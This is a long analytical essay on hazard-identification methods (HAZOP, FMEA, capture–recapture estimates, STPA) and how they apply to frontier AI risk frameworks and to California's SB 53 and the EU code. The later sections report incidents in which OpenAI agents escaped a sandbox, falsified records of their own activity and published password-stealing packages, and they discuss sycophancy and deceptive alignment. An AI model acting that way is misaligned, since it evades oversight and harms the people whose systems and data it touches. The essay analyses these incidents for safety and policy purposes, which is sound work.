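Professional HAZOP leaders can argue that these studies mostly measure poorly run reviews. Process Improvement Institute, a consultancy that has led thousands of HAZOPs, maintains that a good one finds nearly all the major accident scenarios. A good HAZOP needs an experienced leader, expert team members, accurate drawings and separate reviews of start-up, shutdown and maintenance.

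At several sites, the consultancy asked two equally expert teams to review the same unit independently. Their findings overlapped by 80%, and each team missed only 5% of the major scenarios that the other found. These results are much better than the London clinic's. However, the consultancy's account does not give the number of sites or scenarios, or explain how it matched the two teams' findings.

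The conditions also seem to be rare. The consultancy estimates that 70% to 80% of major accidents happen outside routine operation, yet more than 80% of the HAZOPs it has audited did not cover those periods properly. Rushton and colleagues found large differences in practice among ten offshore operators, and considered some procedures deficient in the same area. *Assessing the completeness of safeguard identification in hazards* (2025) found that the completeness of the safeguards listed in HAZOPs varied significantly with the leader's experience. An excellent review can therefore find nearly everything while an ordinary one misses a great deal.

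MacGregor complains that people usually blame a missed hazard on an inexperienced leader or poor support, and rarely on the method. This reasoning can become circular, because if people treat every missed hazard as proof of a bad review, no accident could show that HAZOP itself has limits. The practitioners' claim can be tested only if someone judges a review's quality before learning what it missed.

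### Estimating the hazards that nobody found

Comparing two incomplete lists of hazards can give a rough idea of how many are missing from both. Biologists use the same method, called capture–recapture, to count animals. They catch some fish, mark them, put them back and later catch some more. If a third of the new catch is marked, they probably marked about a third of the fish in the lake.

Suppose one team finds 60 hazards, another finds 50, and 20 are on both lists. The second team found 20 of the first team's 60, or one third. If it is equally good at finding other hazards, its 50 are also about one third of the total, which must be about 150. In general:

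N = n1 × n2 / m

Here N is the estimated total number of hazards, n1 and n2 are the numbers each team found, and m is the number both teams found. In the example, N = 60 × 50 / 20 = 150. Together the teams found 60 + 50 − 20 = 90 different hazards, so they probably missed about 60.

Potts and colleagues used a slightly adjusted version of this formula for the London clinic. They counted each partial match as half a match and estimated a total of about 190 risks. Together, the two workshops had found about 110 of these, or 58%.

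The formula assumes that the searches are independent, so that a hazard on one team's list is no more likely than any other to be on the other team's. Real teams often have the same blind spots, which breaks this assumption. Suppose the plant in the example really has 250 hazards, but 100 of them are outside the drawings that both teams use. If the teams had searched all 250 independently, they would have had about 60 × 50 / 250 = 12 hazards in common. Because they both search only the same 150, they have 20. The formula then gives 60 × 50 / 20 = 150, which leaves out the other 100 hazards.

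The result can be just as misleading if some hazards are obvious and others obscure. Suppose there are 50 obvious hazards, which both teams find, and 200 obscure ones, of which each team finds a random 20. Each team has 70 hazards, and they share about 52, so the estimated total is 70 × 70 / 52, or about 94. The teams have found about 88 between them, so they would conclude that they had missed about six when they had missed about 162.

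This happened to some extent in London. Both workshops used the same diagram, which covered only tasks under the clinic's direct control. Earlier investigations had identified communication with other services, particularly family doctors, as a key problem, but it was largely absent from both lists. Neither workshop mentioned hygiene or needle safety, even though the clinic took blood samples. The FMEA group did discuss whether patients understood their treatment, but set the subject aside because it didn't fit the method's structure.

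The estimate can also be too high. If one team looks mainly at equipment and the other at people, their lists will overlap little even if both teams do their jobs well. Researchers may also fail to notice that two differently worded entries describe the same hazard. So a large overlap does not prove that two lists are nearly complete. A small overlap shows that at least one team missed a lot, which anyone can check by reading the other team's list, but it does not give a precise count of what is missing.

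With the consultancy's figures, if two teams each found 100 major scenarios and 95 were on both lists, the formula would give a total of about 105, nearly all of which the teams had found. But if both teams had ignored start-up and shutdown, the overlap could be just as large even though most of the possible major accidents were on neither list.

### What counts as one hazard

All these percentages depend on how people divide up the hazards. The couple with the visiting child could list "stairs" as one hazard, or "no gate at the top", "loose carpet" and "toys on the steps" as three. The house is equally dangerous either way, but the longer list looks more thorough.

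In London, the SWIFT group listed the risk that a patient might not know they had been invited to the clinic. The FMEA group split this into two risks, depending on who had sent the invitation. When two of the researchers first compared the lists independently, their agreement on which risks matched was only moderate, at 0.48 on a scale where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement, so they added the category of partial matches.

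The estimate depends heavily on how partial matches are counted. Counting them as full matches would lower it from 190 risks to about 150, and ignoring them would raise it to about 260. The same findings from the two workshops would be about 70% of the total in the first case and about 45% in the second.

MacGregor found that HAZOPs often list the same cause under several deviations, so a long report may contain fewer ideas than it seems to. Some repetition is useful, because a team that misses a problem under "more flow" may notice it under "more pressure". But the repeats should not count as new discoveries. Turner suggests scoring a new hazard as 1 point, a partly copied one as 0.5 and a cross-reference as 0.1.

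The same difficulty makes it easy to misjudge AI companies' lists. "Cybersecurity" is one entry in a frontier safety framework, but it covers password theft, attacks on power stations and a model escaping from its own test. A company with three broad categories may cover more threats than a company with ten narrow ones, but its categories may also be so broad that nobody can tell which threats it has considered.

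### Whether the missed hazards are the severe ones

A review that misses half the hazards might still be good enough if those hazards are minor. Taylor and colleagues therefore gave a second definition of completeness, the share of the total expected loss that comes from the hazards an analysis finds. Suppose a plant has ten hazards, nine with an expected loss of $1 million each and one of $91 million. A team that misses only the last one has found 90% of the hazards, but they account for just 9% of the expected loss.

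People may find the worst hazards first. A big explosion is easier to imagine than a mislabelled form, and a HAZOP gives the team several chances to think of the explosion. The consultancy's teams agreed more closely on major scenarios than on findings in general, which fits this.

In London, the FMEA group gave 12 risks its highest rating and wanted to analyse them further. Five of these had a partial match on the SWIFT list, and the other seven had no match. The seven included recording the wrong dose and failing to make sure that a patient understood a new dose. These errors matter because warfarin can cause dangerous bleeding.

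The Danish project also nearly missed a serious hazard. During final checks, the team found that a single fault in the control computer could open the valve at the bottom of the distillation kettle at any time, which might release boiling methanol. The team had noticed the general problem months earlier, so better brainstorming would not have helped. They lost track of it because someone had written an ambiguous note about what to do and a few partial fixes had made the problem seem smaller. OpenAI's staff made a similar mistake with the agents' message board before the Hugging Face breach.

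MacGregor tried to estimate how many serious omissions there are. One facilitator's reviews in a year contained 6,379 causes, and MacGregor assumed that HAZOP would miss 51%, that 10% of the missed causes could lead to a leak, and that 10% of those lacked adequate safeguards. This gives about 32 potentially serious accidents. Both 10% figures are guesses, and the 51% comes from comparing list lengths, so the result mainly shows how a small share of severe omissions can add up across many reviews.

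### Why similar AI lists are weak evidence

All five AI companies compared earlier name chemical and biological weapons, and four name cyberattack. Capture–recapture shows why this agreement doesn't mean they have found the main dangers.

OpenAI tracks three categories and Google names four. If Google's category for machine-learning research counts as a match for OpenAI's self-improvement category, all three of OpenAI's categories are on Google's list. The formula then gives an estimate of 3 × 4 / 3 = 4 kinds of severe AI danger in total, which would mean Google's list is complete, though Google doesn't claim that.

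The calculation is unsound because the companies did not search independently. Four of the five belong to the Frontier Model Forum, which publishes advice on which risks to cover, and the companies must follow some of the same laws. A list that resembles another company's may therefore add almost no new information.

The published lists show the dangers that companies selected, which may be far fewer than they found. Two companies could each identify 100 dangers, with very little overlap, then apply similar severity tests and end up with the same four categories. Their agreement would reflect the similar tests, so readers could infer very little from it about dangers that neither company had considered.

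Agreement between companies is some evidence that the listed categories matter, but weak evidence about what is missing. If several companies with different models all think that biological weapons deserve attention, that is a reason to take the threat seriously, although a weaker one if they relied on the same experts. Differences between lists can be more useful because they give a company something specific to investigate. For example, Google's category for manipulation is a reason for the other companies to explain why they have none.

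A company could get better evidence by having two teams search the same model separately and write down every hazard before anyone applies the selection criteria. A small overlap between their lists would strongly suggest that each team had missed a lot. A large overlap would be reassuring only if the teams had different information and different ideas about what a hazard is. If the company told both to look for dangerous capabilities, they might agree almost completely and both miss a tendency such as the flattery in GPT-4o, just as both London workshops missed the problems outside their shared diagram.

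## STPA, a method that starts from losses

HAZOP looks for deviations and FMEA looks for failures, so both are poorly suited to finding accidents in which every part does what its designers intended. The Mars Polar Lander, for example, had sensors in its legs to detect landing. Unfolding the legs during the descent also set off the sensors. Engineers expected this, but nobody had included it in the software's requirements, so the software shut down the engines while the lander was still 40 metres above the ground.

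The *STPA Handbook* (Leveson and Thomas, 2018) uses this crash to argue for system-theoretic process analysis (STPA), a method Leveson began developing in 2004. Analysts first decide which losses are unacceptable, then work back to the actions that could cause them. The couple with the visiting child could lock away every dangerous object and still have an accident because each thought the other was watching. Analysts using STPA would look at who was supposed to be watching and how each of them would know.

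### From a loss to its causes

A loss is damage to anything that people with a stake in the system value. Losses usually include deaths and injuries, but they can also include leaked data or a failed mission.

The analysts then list the hazards, which in STPA are states of the whole system that would lead to a loss under the worst conditions. At a nuclear power plant, the hazards include a release of radioactive material but not the wind that carries it towards a city, because engineers can't control the wind. Leveson and Thomas recommend having no more than about seven to ten hazards at this stage. Reversing each hazard gives a constraint, such as "the plant must not release radioactive material".

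Next, the analysts draw a control structure, a diagram of who or what gives commands, who or what receives them, and what information comes back. In an aircraft, the pilots command the automatic systems, which command the brakes, and sensors report the speed of the wheels. A controller, which gives commands, can be a person, a computer or an organisation. Each controller has a process model, its picture of what is happening, and an accident can follow if that picture is wrong, as when the lander's software registered a landing that had not happened.

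The analysts check each command in the diagram for four kinds of unsafe action. Someone may fail to give a needed command, or give one that does harm. A useful command may also come at the wrong time or in the wrong order, or last too long or stop too soon. Leveson and Thomas call these four categories "provably complete", but that applies only to the kinds of mistake. A team can consider all four and still not think of the one situation in which a normal command would be dangerous.

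Finally, the team works out what could cause each unsafe action. A controller may break down, follow bad rules or receive a bad command from a higher-level controller. It may also have an incorrect model of the process it controls because feedback is wrong, late or missing. The team also looks for ways a correct command could fail to have its intended effect.

### A chatbot and a distressed user

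Suppose a company applies STPA to a general-purpose chatbot. One user can't sleep after his divorce and talks with the chatbot every night for six weeks.

The company defines the loss as a user's death or serious psychological injury. The hazard is that the chatbot repeatedly strengthens a distressed user's harmful beliefs or isolation. Like the wind at the power plant, the man's divorce is outside the company's control, but the chatbot's replies are within it. The company therefore sets two constraints. The chatbot must not strengthen such beliefs or isolation, and if it does, the company must notice and respond.

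The control structure has two levels:

| Controller | What it acts on | Actions | Feedback it receives |
|---|---|---|---|
| Company | Chatbot model | Trains it, writes its instructions, releases and withdraws versions | Test results, user ratings, amount of use |
| Chatbot model | User | Replies, questions a belief, suggests outside help | The user's messages |

"Control" is a slightly odd word for the second row, since the man can ignore the chatbot and also gives it instructions. Leveson and Thomas do not assume that anyone obeys a command, but they associate control with authority, which a chatbot lacks. They also say that drawing an arrow in the wrong direction usually matters little, because a later step should reveal the same problem.

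The table below gives one unsafe action of each kind, with an example about aircraft brakes adapted from the handbook for comparison.

| Kind of unsafe action | Automatic aircraft brakes | Chatbot |
|---|---|---|
| Not given when needed | They do not engage on landing | It does not suggest outside help, although the man's messages have grown more hopeless all week |
| Given when harmful | They engage during take-off | It agrees that all his friends have turned against him |
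| Wrong time or order | They engage too long after touchdown | It suggests seeing a doctor only after he has stopped speaking to anyone else |
| Wrong duration | They release before the aircraft has slowed enough | It keeps a comforting conversation going until dawn, night after night |

Each entry includes the situation that makes the action unsafe. A chatbot that agrees with someone about a rude colleague usually does no harm, and a comforting conversation may help a lonely person. Banning agreement or comfort altogether would make the product worse for nearly everyone. STPA helps a company write a narrower rule, such as one that forbids the chatbot from endorsing a user's belief that everyone is against him when he shows signs of losing touch with reality.

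The company then asks why the chatbot might agree that the man's friends have turned against him. One possible cause is training on user approval, such as the thumbs-up ratings that OpenAI used for GPT-4o. The software and the rating button work correctly, but the company's training rule wrongly treats a reply that users like as one that is good for them.

The company can find another cause by applying the same four categories to its own actions. It might fail to withdraw a harmful version of the model because it has no feedback about harm. Suppose the man sends 20 messages a night in the first week and 200 in the sixth, and gives plenty of good ratings. In the company's figures, he looks like an increasingly satisfied customer. His sister knows that he has stopped answering the phone, but nothing in the diagram connects her to the company.

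These causes suggest different safeguards. The company could stop rewarding the model for ratings from conversations that show signs of distress. It could also have clinicians review a sample of conversations that continue for weeks, or ask users later how they are doing. None of these measures depends on the model crossing a capability threshold.

The example benefits from hindsight about the GPT-4o update of April 2025, so it can't show that a team using STPA in 2024 would have predicted the problem. But the method would at least have required the team to write down what feedback OpenAI received about harm to users, which would have made any missing feedback hard to overlook.

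A framework organised by weapon type would not lead a team to this problem, however carefully the team worked. Its threat models start with an attacker who wants help making a weapon. The man in the example does not want to hurt anybody, and the chatbot gives him no dangerous information. Adding nuclear or radiological weapons to the list would only give the team more attackers to consider.

### The power industry's trials

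The Electric Power Research Institute (EPRI), whose members include electricity companies, tried STPA and five other methods on digital control systems for nuclear plants. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards Digital Instrumentation and Control Systems* (2013), a meeting transcript, records what the EPRI team told the regulator's advisers.

One trial was a blind test based on a real event. During a routine check at a plant, operators switched on an emergency cooling pump two or three times, and each time it immediately switched itself off. A leaking valve had let in enough steam to keep the pump's turbine turning at about 700 revolutions per minute, but the control room had no display of turbine speed. To protect the turbine, the software cut off its steam if it reached 1,000 revolutions per minute before the start signal arrived. A turbine starting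 from rest could not reach that speed in time, but this one did because it was already turning.

EPRI gave two researchers from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) a diagram of the system without revealing the cause. About three days later, they returned a list of ways the system could misbehave that included the real cause. Bruce Geddes, who presented the trial for EPRI, told the advisers that neither FMEA nor a fault tree would have revealed the cause. A fault tree works back from one unwanted event through the combinations of failures that could produce it.

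This is good evidence that people can use STPA to find a cause that involves no broken control equipment. But it was one test on one system, and one of the two researchers was Thomas, who later co-wrote the handbook. EPRI had also chosen the kind of accident STPA is designed to find. The result doesn't show how many other causes the researchers missed, or how many items on their list were unimportant.

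HAZOP did better than FMEA in another of EPRI's trials. At a different plant, a technician replacing a failed communication module had dropped a screw. The screw shorted the board behind the modules and disabled a second module, which led to a plant shutdown. Engineers with about 30 years' experience had left a failure of that board out of their FMEA, but they identified it in a HAZOP after a specialist had taken them through the method at least twice. They already knew about the accident, so this was a weaker test than the one at MIT. EPRI recommended combining methods because it was not clear that any single one would be both thorough enough and quick enough.

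The regulator's advisers liked how orderly STPA was but were less convinced that it was new. John Stetkar called it "nothing more than a truth table", a table of every possible combination of conditions. Dennis Bley pointed out that STPA's types of unsafe action closely resemble HAZOP's guide words. Thomas answered that these categories come from control theory rather than experience, and that the table was only half the method.

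Stetkar also worried that analysts would lose interest long before the end of the table. For the command to open one valve further, EPRI considered whether the plant was in an accident, whether the start signal had arrived, and whether valve position, turbine speed and water flow were each too high, too low or right. That gives 2 × 2 × 3 × 3 × 3 = 108 combinations, and an expert has to judge each one for every way the command could go wrong. Thomas said logic could reduce this table to about seven rows. EPRI analysed only this command in full, and Geddes estimated that finishing every method on every example would have produced a report of 500 or 600 pages.

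### Experiments in software and vehicles

A controlled experiment allows a fairer comparison, because similar people use each method under the same conditions. In *A Controlled Experiment for the Empirical Evaluation of Safety Analysis Techniques*, Abdulkhaleq and Wagner (2015) divided 21 students at the University of Stuttgart into three groups. Each group used STPA, FMEA and fault trees once, each on a different system (train doors, anti-lock brakes and an aircraft collision warning system). The students had about two hours of training in each method and two hours for each analysis. They had to list safety requirements, such as a rule that the train doors must stay closed while the train is moving.

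| Method | Share of all listed requirements | Share of requirement types | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|
| STPA | 44% | 70% | 116 minutes |
| FMEA | 33% | 60% | 94 minutes |
| Fault trees | 23% | 30% | 88 minutes |

STPA came out ahead on both measures of what the students found, but the total includes only requirements that the students listed, so it leaves out any that every group missed. The shares in the first column also add up to 100%, which suggests that Abdulkhaleq and Wagner added the three lists together without removing duplicates, unless no two groups listed the same requirement. If they did keep duplicates, the 44% mainly shows that the STPA lists were longer.

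The second column should be less sensitive to duplicates, because it counts different types of requirement, such as those about missing feedback. However, the researchers based these types partly on a classification by Leveson, which may have favoured STPA. The sample was also smaller than it looks, because each group combined its findings, leaving nine lists to compare, three for each method. Per minute of work, STPA produced only about 10% more than FMEA.

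*Comparison of the FMEA and STPA safety analysis methods* (Sulaman, Beer and colleagues, 2017) found less difference between the methods in a case study of a car system that warns drivers of a collision and brakes if they do not react. The researchers applied FMEA to the system, compared the results with an STPA analysis of it that some of them had published in 2014, and concluded that the two methods gave similar results. The comparison was qualitative and covered one system, and the researchers did both analyses themselves. They also used a version of FMEA adapted for software, which may have reduced STPA's usual advantage.

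These studies make the handbook's claims look too strong. Leveson and Thomas write that in every comparison, analysts using STPA found all the causes that older methods revealed and many more, with much less time and money. The Stuttgart students needed 23% longer for STPA than for FMEA, although experienced analysts might be faster. STPA is probably a useful addition to older methods, particularly for software and human decisions. The size of its advantage probably depends on the system and the people doing the work.

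### Using hazard analysis on advanced AI

Researchers have only recently begun to apply STPA to frontier AI. In *Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA*, Mylius (2025) found that the method can identify causes that a less structured analysis may miss, and recommended it as a check on companies' existing thresholds and tests. Mylius also reported that no frontier company at the time described in detail a structured approach to finding and analysing hazards.

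*Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk* (2026) applies the method to loss of control, using one hazard as an illustration. One of the constraints is that safeguards and oversight must always match or exceed the real capabilities and autonomy of the deployed model. OpenAI's July tests show why this matters, because the company had underestimated what its prototype could do. But OpenAI never planned to release that prototype, so a team that took "deployed" to mean "released" would not have applied the constraint to it. The wording of a constraint can therefore leave the same kind of gap as a company's list of threats.

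Other researchers want AI companies to adopt more of traditional safety engineering than STPA alone. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) examines safety cases, which are structured arguments, supported by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. The researchers object that safety cases for frontier AI concentrate on whether a finished model passes its tests. Aircraft engineers rely on decisions made throughout the design as well as on test results, and Feakins and colleagues think AI developers should likewise identify and control hazards from the start of development.

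This would help in the chatbot example, because the harmful decision there comes during training. But Feakins and colleagues illustrate their approach with CBRN capabilities and deceptive alignment, in which a model hides its real aims. Both are close to categories that companies already name, so their illustration can't show whether the approach would reveal a danger missing from the companies' lists.

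A company that found an unlisted hazard might still have trouble finding a test for it. *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (Yu, Engelmann and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 210 AI safety benchmarks, or standard tests. It classified 170 (81%) as tests of known risks with triggers chosen in advance, such as a fixed set of harmful requests. Another 33 looked for new versions of partly understood risks, and only two looked for entirely unforeseen ones. The chatbot company would probably have to build its own test of how replies change over six weeks. A set of single questions would not be enough, because each reply might look kind and reasonable by itself.

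### What analysts can still leave out

STPA still requires somebody to decide which losses count, and that same choice makes threat lists incomplete. Leveson and Thomas allow management, regulators or customers to make it. If the chatbot company's managers included only events that kill thousands of people, the analysis would probably leave out the man in the example at the first step. The handbook advises analysts to write down any losses they deliberately exclude. That would be useful in a frontier safety framework, because readers could see that the company had considered psychological injury and excluded it.

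STPA gives analysts some chance to correct their early choices. If they find an unsafe action that does not lead to any hazard they have listed, Leveson and Thomas tell them to consider adding a new one. But they will find that action only if the diagram includes the relevant person or system.

A diagram showing only a company, a chatbot and a user leaves out other people the chatbot can harm. When Grok edited photographs to undress women, the people harmed were often not the users who made the requests, so an analyst working from that diagram might have concluded that everyone was getting what they wanted. The diagram also omits other businesses that build products on the same model. A business that sold the model as a virtual companion might write the chatbot's instructions and see its users' complaints, while the original developer knew very little about either.

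The output can also be too long for people to use. *Using STPA in Compliance with ISO 26262 for Developing a Safe Architecture* (2017) applied the method to a fully automated vehicle alongside an existing car safety standard. It identified 24 kinds of accident, 176 hazards (the handbook recommends seven to ten), 27 unsafe control actions and 129 unsafe scenarios. A safety team that spent one working day on each scenario would need about six months.

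STPA also does not show the team which scenarios to examine first. Analysts can sort them by the loss they lead to, so those that could kill someone come before those that annoy customers. But the method deliberately considers the worst case and does not estimate probability, so two scenarios that both end in a death get equal weight, even if one could happen every week and the other needs five unlikely coincidences. A company would have to add its own estimates of likelihood, which are hard to make for something that has never happened.

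No study has yet established what share of a system's hazards STPA finds. The Stuttgart total came from the students' own lists, and the MIT researchers were looking for one cause that EPRI already knew. A better test would resemble the Danish study of the methanol unit. An AI company could record its STPA findings before it releases a model and compare them with the following year's incidents. As in the Danish study, the result would be an upper limit on the share found, and it would also leave out harms that nobody reports to the company.

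## California's closed definition and the European Union's open search

Anyone who uses STPA must first decide which losses count. California and the European Union have now made part of that decision for AI companies. In California, a company needs a framework only for risks that fit a fixed definition of catastrophe. The EU names four risks that companies must always assess and asks them to look for others.

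California's rule is the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53), which took effect on 1 January 2026. In the European Union, the AI Act sets general duties for developers of the most advanced models, and the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice offers a detailed way to meet them. Companies must obey the Act, but signing the code, as OpenAI has done, is voluntary.

### What California counts as a catastrophe

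SB 53's main duties apply to developers that earn more than $500 million a year and have trained a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. They must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risk, follow it and review it every year. The text in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), part of a database of AI laws, defines a catastrophic risk as one that is foreseeable and material and meets three conditions:

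- The model would materially contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion of property damage or loss.
- The harm would come from a single incident.
- In that incident, the model would give expert-level help with a CBRN weapon, evade the control of its developer or user, or act without meaningful human oversight in a way that is a cyberattack or would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it.

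The law excludes risks from lawful federal government activity and from information that people can find in much the same form without AI. It also excludes harm that a model and other software cause together if the model did not materially contribute. A fall in share prices does not count as property damage.

These invented cases show where the boundary lies.

| Harm | Catastrophic under SB 53? | Reason |
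|---|---|---|
| A model helps a novice make a nerve agent that kills 60 people | Yes | Expert-level help with a chemical weapon |
| Unsupervised agents hack a power grid and cause $2 billion of damage | Yes | A cyberattack without human oversight |
| A criminal directs a model through the same attack, step by step | Probably not | A human supervised the model |
| A model helps someone build an ordinary bomb that kills 60 people | No | The bomb is not a CBRN weapon |
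| A chatbot contributes to 400 suicides over a year | No | The deaths are separate, and the conduct is not listed |
| An agent's false reports wipe $5 billion off a company's share price | No | Lost share value does not count |

Because of the condition about human oversight, help with hacking counts only when no human is in charge, although help with a nerve agent counts either way. A company that wanted to do the minimum could therefore leave criminals' use of its model for cyberattacks out of its Californian framework, even though that is one of the dangers the industry takes most seriously.

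Neither the deaths of ChatGPT users nor the pictures people made with Grok would meet SB 53's definition. California deals with some such harms through other laws. In September 2026, more than a year after the first family sued OpenAI, Governor Gavin Newsom signed SB 1119, which protects children who use companion chatbots. According to WilmerHale's *California Finalizes Next Wave of State AI and Privacy Regulation* (2026), operators will need independent child safety audits, and an injured child or their parents can sue.

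Legislators narrowed SB 53 on purpose. A California State Assembly committee analysis lists late changes to the bill, including new exemptions and a requirement that some kinds of incident actually cause harm to be reportable.

The definition may also be slow to change, although a spokesperson for Newsom told Mission Local, a San Francisco news site, that the law "was designed to be updated based on evolving threats". The law requires a yearly review only of which models and developers it should apply to. According to the Carnegie Endowment (2025), a research institute, this needs attention because more efficient training could let developers build riskier models below the computing threshold. Nobody has a similar duty to check whether the definition of catastrophe leaves out a new danger.

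### The two tracks of the European code

The Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter* page reproduces the part of the European code that deals with severe risks, which the code calls systemic risks. Companies must identify these risks in two ways.

The first is a list of four risks that every signatory must assess for every covered model:

- CBRN attacks or accidents
- loss of control
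- large-scale, sophisticated cyberattacks
- harmful manipulation, which means strategically distorting what large populations or important decision-makers believe or do

The cyberattack category includes lowering the barriers for malicious people, so it covers the criminal whom California's definition probably leaves out.

The second is a search in which a company lists the risks that its model might pose to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights or society as a whole. It has to consider outside research, earlier incidents and near misses, and anything relevant from the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises these models. The code also gives examples to draw on, including public mental health, the environment, concentrated power and intimate images made without consent. These examples cover both of the harms that OpenAI and xAI failed to prevent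 in 2025.

Next, the company considers the nature of each risk and where it might come from. The code suggests 14 capabilities, such as long-term planning, and ten tendencies, such as discriminatory bias or colluding with other models. It also suggests 13 features of the model or its setting, including how many people use it. Companies can add their own items, because the lists are not meant to be complete.

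The company then decides which of the risks are systemic. A systemic risk must have three essential features:

- It is specific to high-impact capabilities, meaning those that match or exceed the most advanced models'.
- It has a significant impact on the EU market.
- That impact can spread at scale through the businesses and people who use the model.

This definition limits the search much more than the long lists suggest. The examples include intimate images, but people can make them with fairly simple software, so a company could reasonably conclude that the risk is not specific to the most advanced models and exclude it. It could exclude flattery for the same reason.

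If a risk passes, the company writes scenarios, tests the model, estimates how likely and how severe the harm is, and decides whether the risk is acceptable. If it isn't, the company must add safeguards and assess the model again before going ahead. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, notes that the company has to repeat this process until every identified risk is acceptable.

Some of the tests must be open-ended and look for unexpected behaviour. But the code requires them as part of analysing a risk the company has already identified, so finding new kinds of risk is not their main purpose. A tester examining cyberattacks might still notice something else, which the company would then have to consider in its next search.

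### One harm under both rules

Suppose a chatbot with 20 million European users has picked up a slight, unintended bias towards one political party. Over two years of ordinary conversations, it changes the vote of one user in a hundred, or 200,000 people, which could decide a close election.

Under California's definition, this is not a catastrophic risk. Nobody dies, there is no single incident, and changing people's minds is not listed conduct. If the bias were against vaccines and 500 people died of measles, the death toll would be high enough, but the other two conditions would still not be met. It would make no difference if a foreign government had deliberately caused the bias.

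The European answer is less certain. Harmful manipulation is one of the four risks that companies must assess, and a foreign government's campaign would clearly count. If a bias is accidental, though, a company could argue that nobody is "strategically" distorting anything or targeting anyone. Under the code, companies should interpret its risk categories in good faith, in light of how likely and severe a harm is, and that is a good reason to include the bias anyway.

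If the company decides that the bias is not harmful manipulation, the open search gives it another chance.

| Step | What the company does about the biased chatbot |
|---|---|
| Compile possible risks | Adds the bias, because the code's examples include risks to democratic processes |
| Consider nature and sources | Notes the tendency to mislead and the 20 million users |
| Decide whether the risk is systemic | Asks whether it is specific to the most advanced capabilities, significant and able to spread |
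| Analyse it | Writes scenarios, tests long conversations and estimates the likely effect on votes |
| Decide whether it is acceptable | Releases the model, adds safeguards or holds it back |

At the third step, the company would probably have to make a difficult decision. It could exclude the bias because an older, weaker chatbot might have it too, or include it because a more capable chatbot is more persuasive and attracts more users. The second argument seems stronger to the extent that persuasion improves with capability, but a company that preferred the first could defend it plausibly in one paragraph and end its analysis there.

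### How OpenAI answers both regimes

OpenAI uses its Frontier Governance Framework of May 2026 as its official framework in California and as the public summary of its European one. It uses the term "systemic" for both California's catastrophic risks and the EU's systemic risks, and gives them a single definition.

OpenAI's definition combines the two sources. It uses California's figures, but California counts both deaths and serious injuries, while OpenAI mentions only deaths. A chemical leak that blinded 200 people and killed nobody would be large enough to meet California's figure but not OpenAI's. This may not matter in practice, because OpenAI says its definition includes risks that meet its figure but doesn't say it is limited to them.

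The four categories are the ones in the European code. OpenAI writes that it has "a variety of structured processes" for identifying risks, but this document lists no fifth risk from the open search, and none that OpenAI considered and rejected.

That is only one company's public summary. OpenAI published it before August 2026, when the law firm Kennedys expected the relevant part of the AI Act to apply, subject to transitional arrangements. The AI Office can see the unredacted framework, which may list other risks. But outsiders cannot tell whether OpenAI searched thoroughly and found nothing or barely searched.

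The list of four has had a clearer effect. OpenAI dropped persuasion from its Preparedness Framework, but it still has to cover manipulation in the framework it uses for legal compliance.

For each of the four named risks, including manipulation, the code requires measurable tiers based on a model's capabilities, with at least one tier that the model has not reached. A company may use other criteria only for risks it finds through the open search. OpenAI's public framework has no tiers for manipulation. The code also calls for companies to estimate the probability and severity of every identified risk, but OpenAI writes that it currently does so for the other three. Unless the confidential version contains more, OpenAI does not seem to be following the code on manipulation.

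OpenAI's preference for monitoring after release makes sense for slow effects, which are hard to reproduce in a laboratory. Monitoring can also catch a network of accounts spreading the same false story. It would probably be much worse at catching the biased chatbot, because no single conversation would look suspicious. OpenAI's examples of manipulation are influence operations, election interference and other coordinated campaigns, so its staff might not be looking for accidental bias.

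### Enforcement in California

SB 53 allows penalties of up to $1 million per violation, which only California's attorney general can seek. A large developer can be penalised for breaking its own framework, so companies' promises now have some legal force. Fortune (2026) reported that in February 2026 the Midas Project, a watchdog group, alleged that OpenAI had released GPT-5.3-Codex without the misalignment safeguards its framework required for a model with high cybersecurity risk. The group could make this allegation, correct or not, only because OpenAI had written down both the safeguards and when they applied.

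That allegation relied on the Preparedness Framework. Three months later, OpenAI designated the Frontier Governance Framework as its official framework under SB 53. OpenAI says the Preparedness Framework remains the foundation of its approach and goes beyond what the law requires. But the attorney general might now find it harder to treat a broken promise as a violation if the promise appears only in that older policy.

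The Hugging Face breach was a more public test of the law. SB 53 requires developers to report four kinds of "critical safety incident", three of which require physical injury or catastrophic harm. The fourth covers a model that deceives its developer to escape controls, if the deception shows materially increased catastrophic risk. At a hearing in August, a state emergency official said the breach "did not meet the threshold", according to Mission Local.

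Even a closed definition like California's can leave a lot to judgement. The law excludes deception only during a test "designed to elicit this behavior". KQED's *How OpenAI's Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* reports that the law excludes the kind of safety test OpenAI was running, but OpenAI had designed its test to elicit hacking, and some of the agents also falsified records of their own activity. A lawyer could therefore argue that OpenAI did have to report the breach, though they would still have to show that the deception demonstrated a materially greater risk of catastrophe.

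The attorney general, Rob Bonta, has announced an investigation into the breach. At the same hearing, Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the Assembly's privacy and consumer protection committee, said it was "unclear to date if anyone is actually complying" with the law.

OpenAI has asked California to extend the law to models in training and testing. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*, reports that the company wants developers to monitor for conduct that could bypass another organisation's security and expose its confidential information, which is almost exactly what happened in the July breach. This addition would be useful but would not cover a model that escaped and damaged something other than confidential data. Newsom has also ordered officials to recommend a new definition of reportable incidents.

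New York's RAISE Act and a law in Illinois also rely on published safety frameworks and incident reports, according to AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026).

### Enforcement in Europe

OpenAI told the AI Office about the Hugging Face breach. But according to the Institute for Law & AI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting*, OpenAI did not tell the office about an incident in May, when its agents flooded RubyGems, a library of shared software, with hundreds of packages. Some tried to steal users' passwords. OpenAI has not said whether it reported a third incident, a breach of an Australian government health portal in June.

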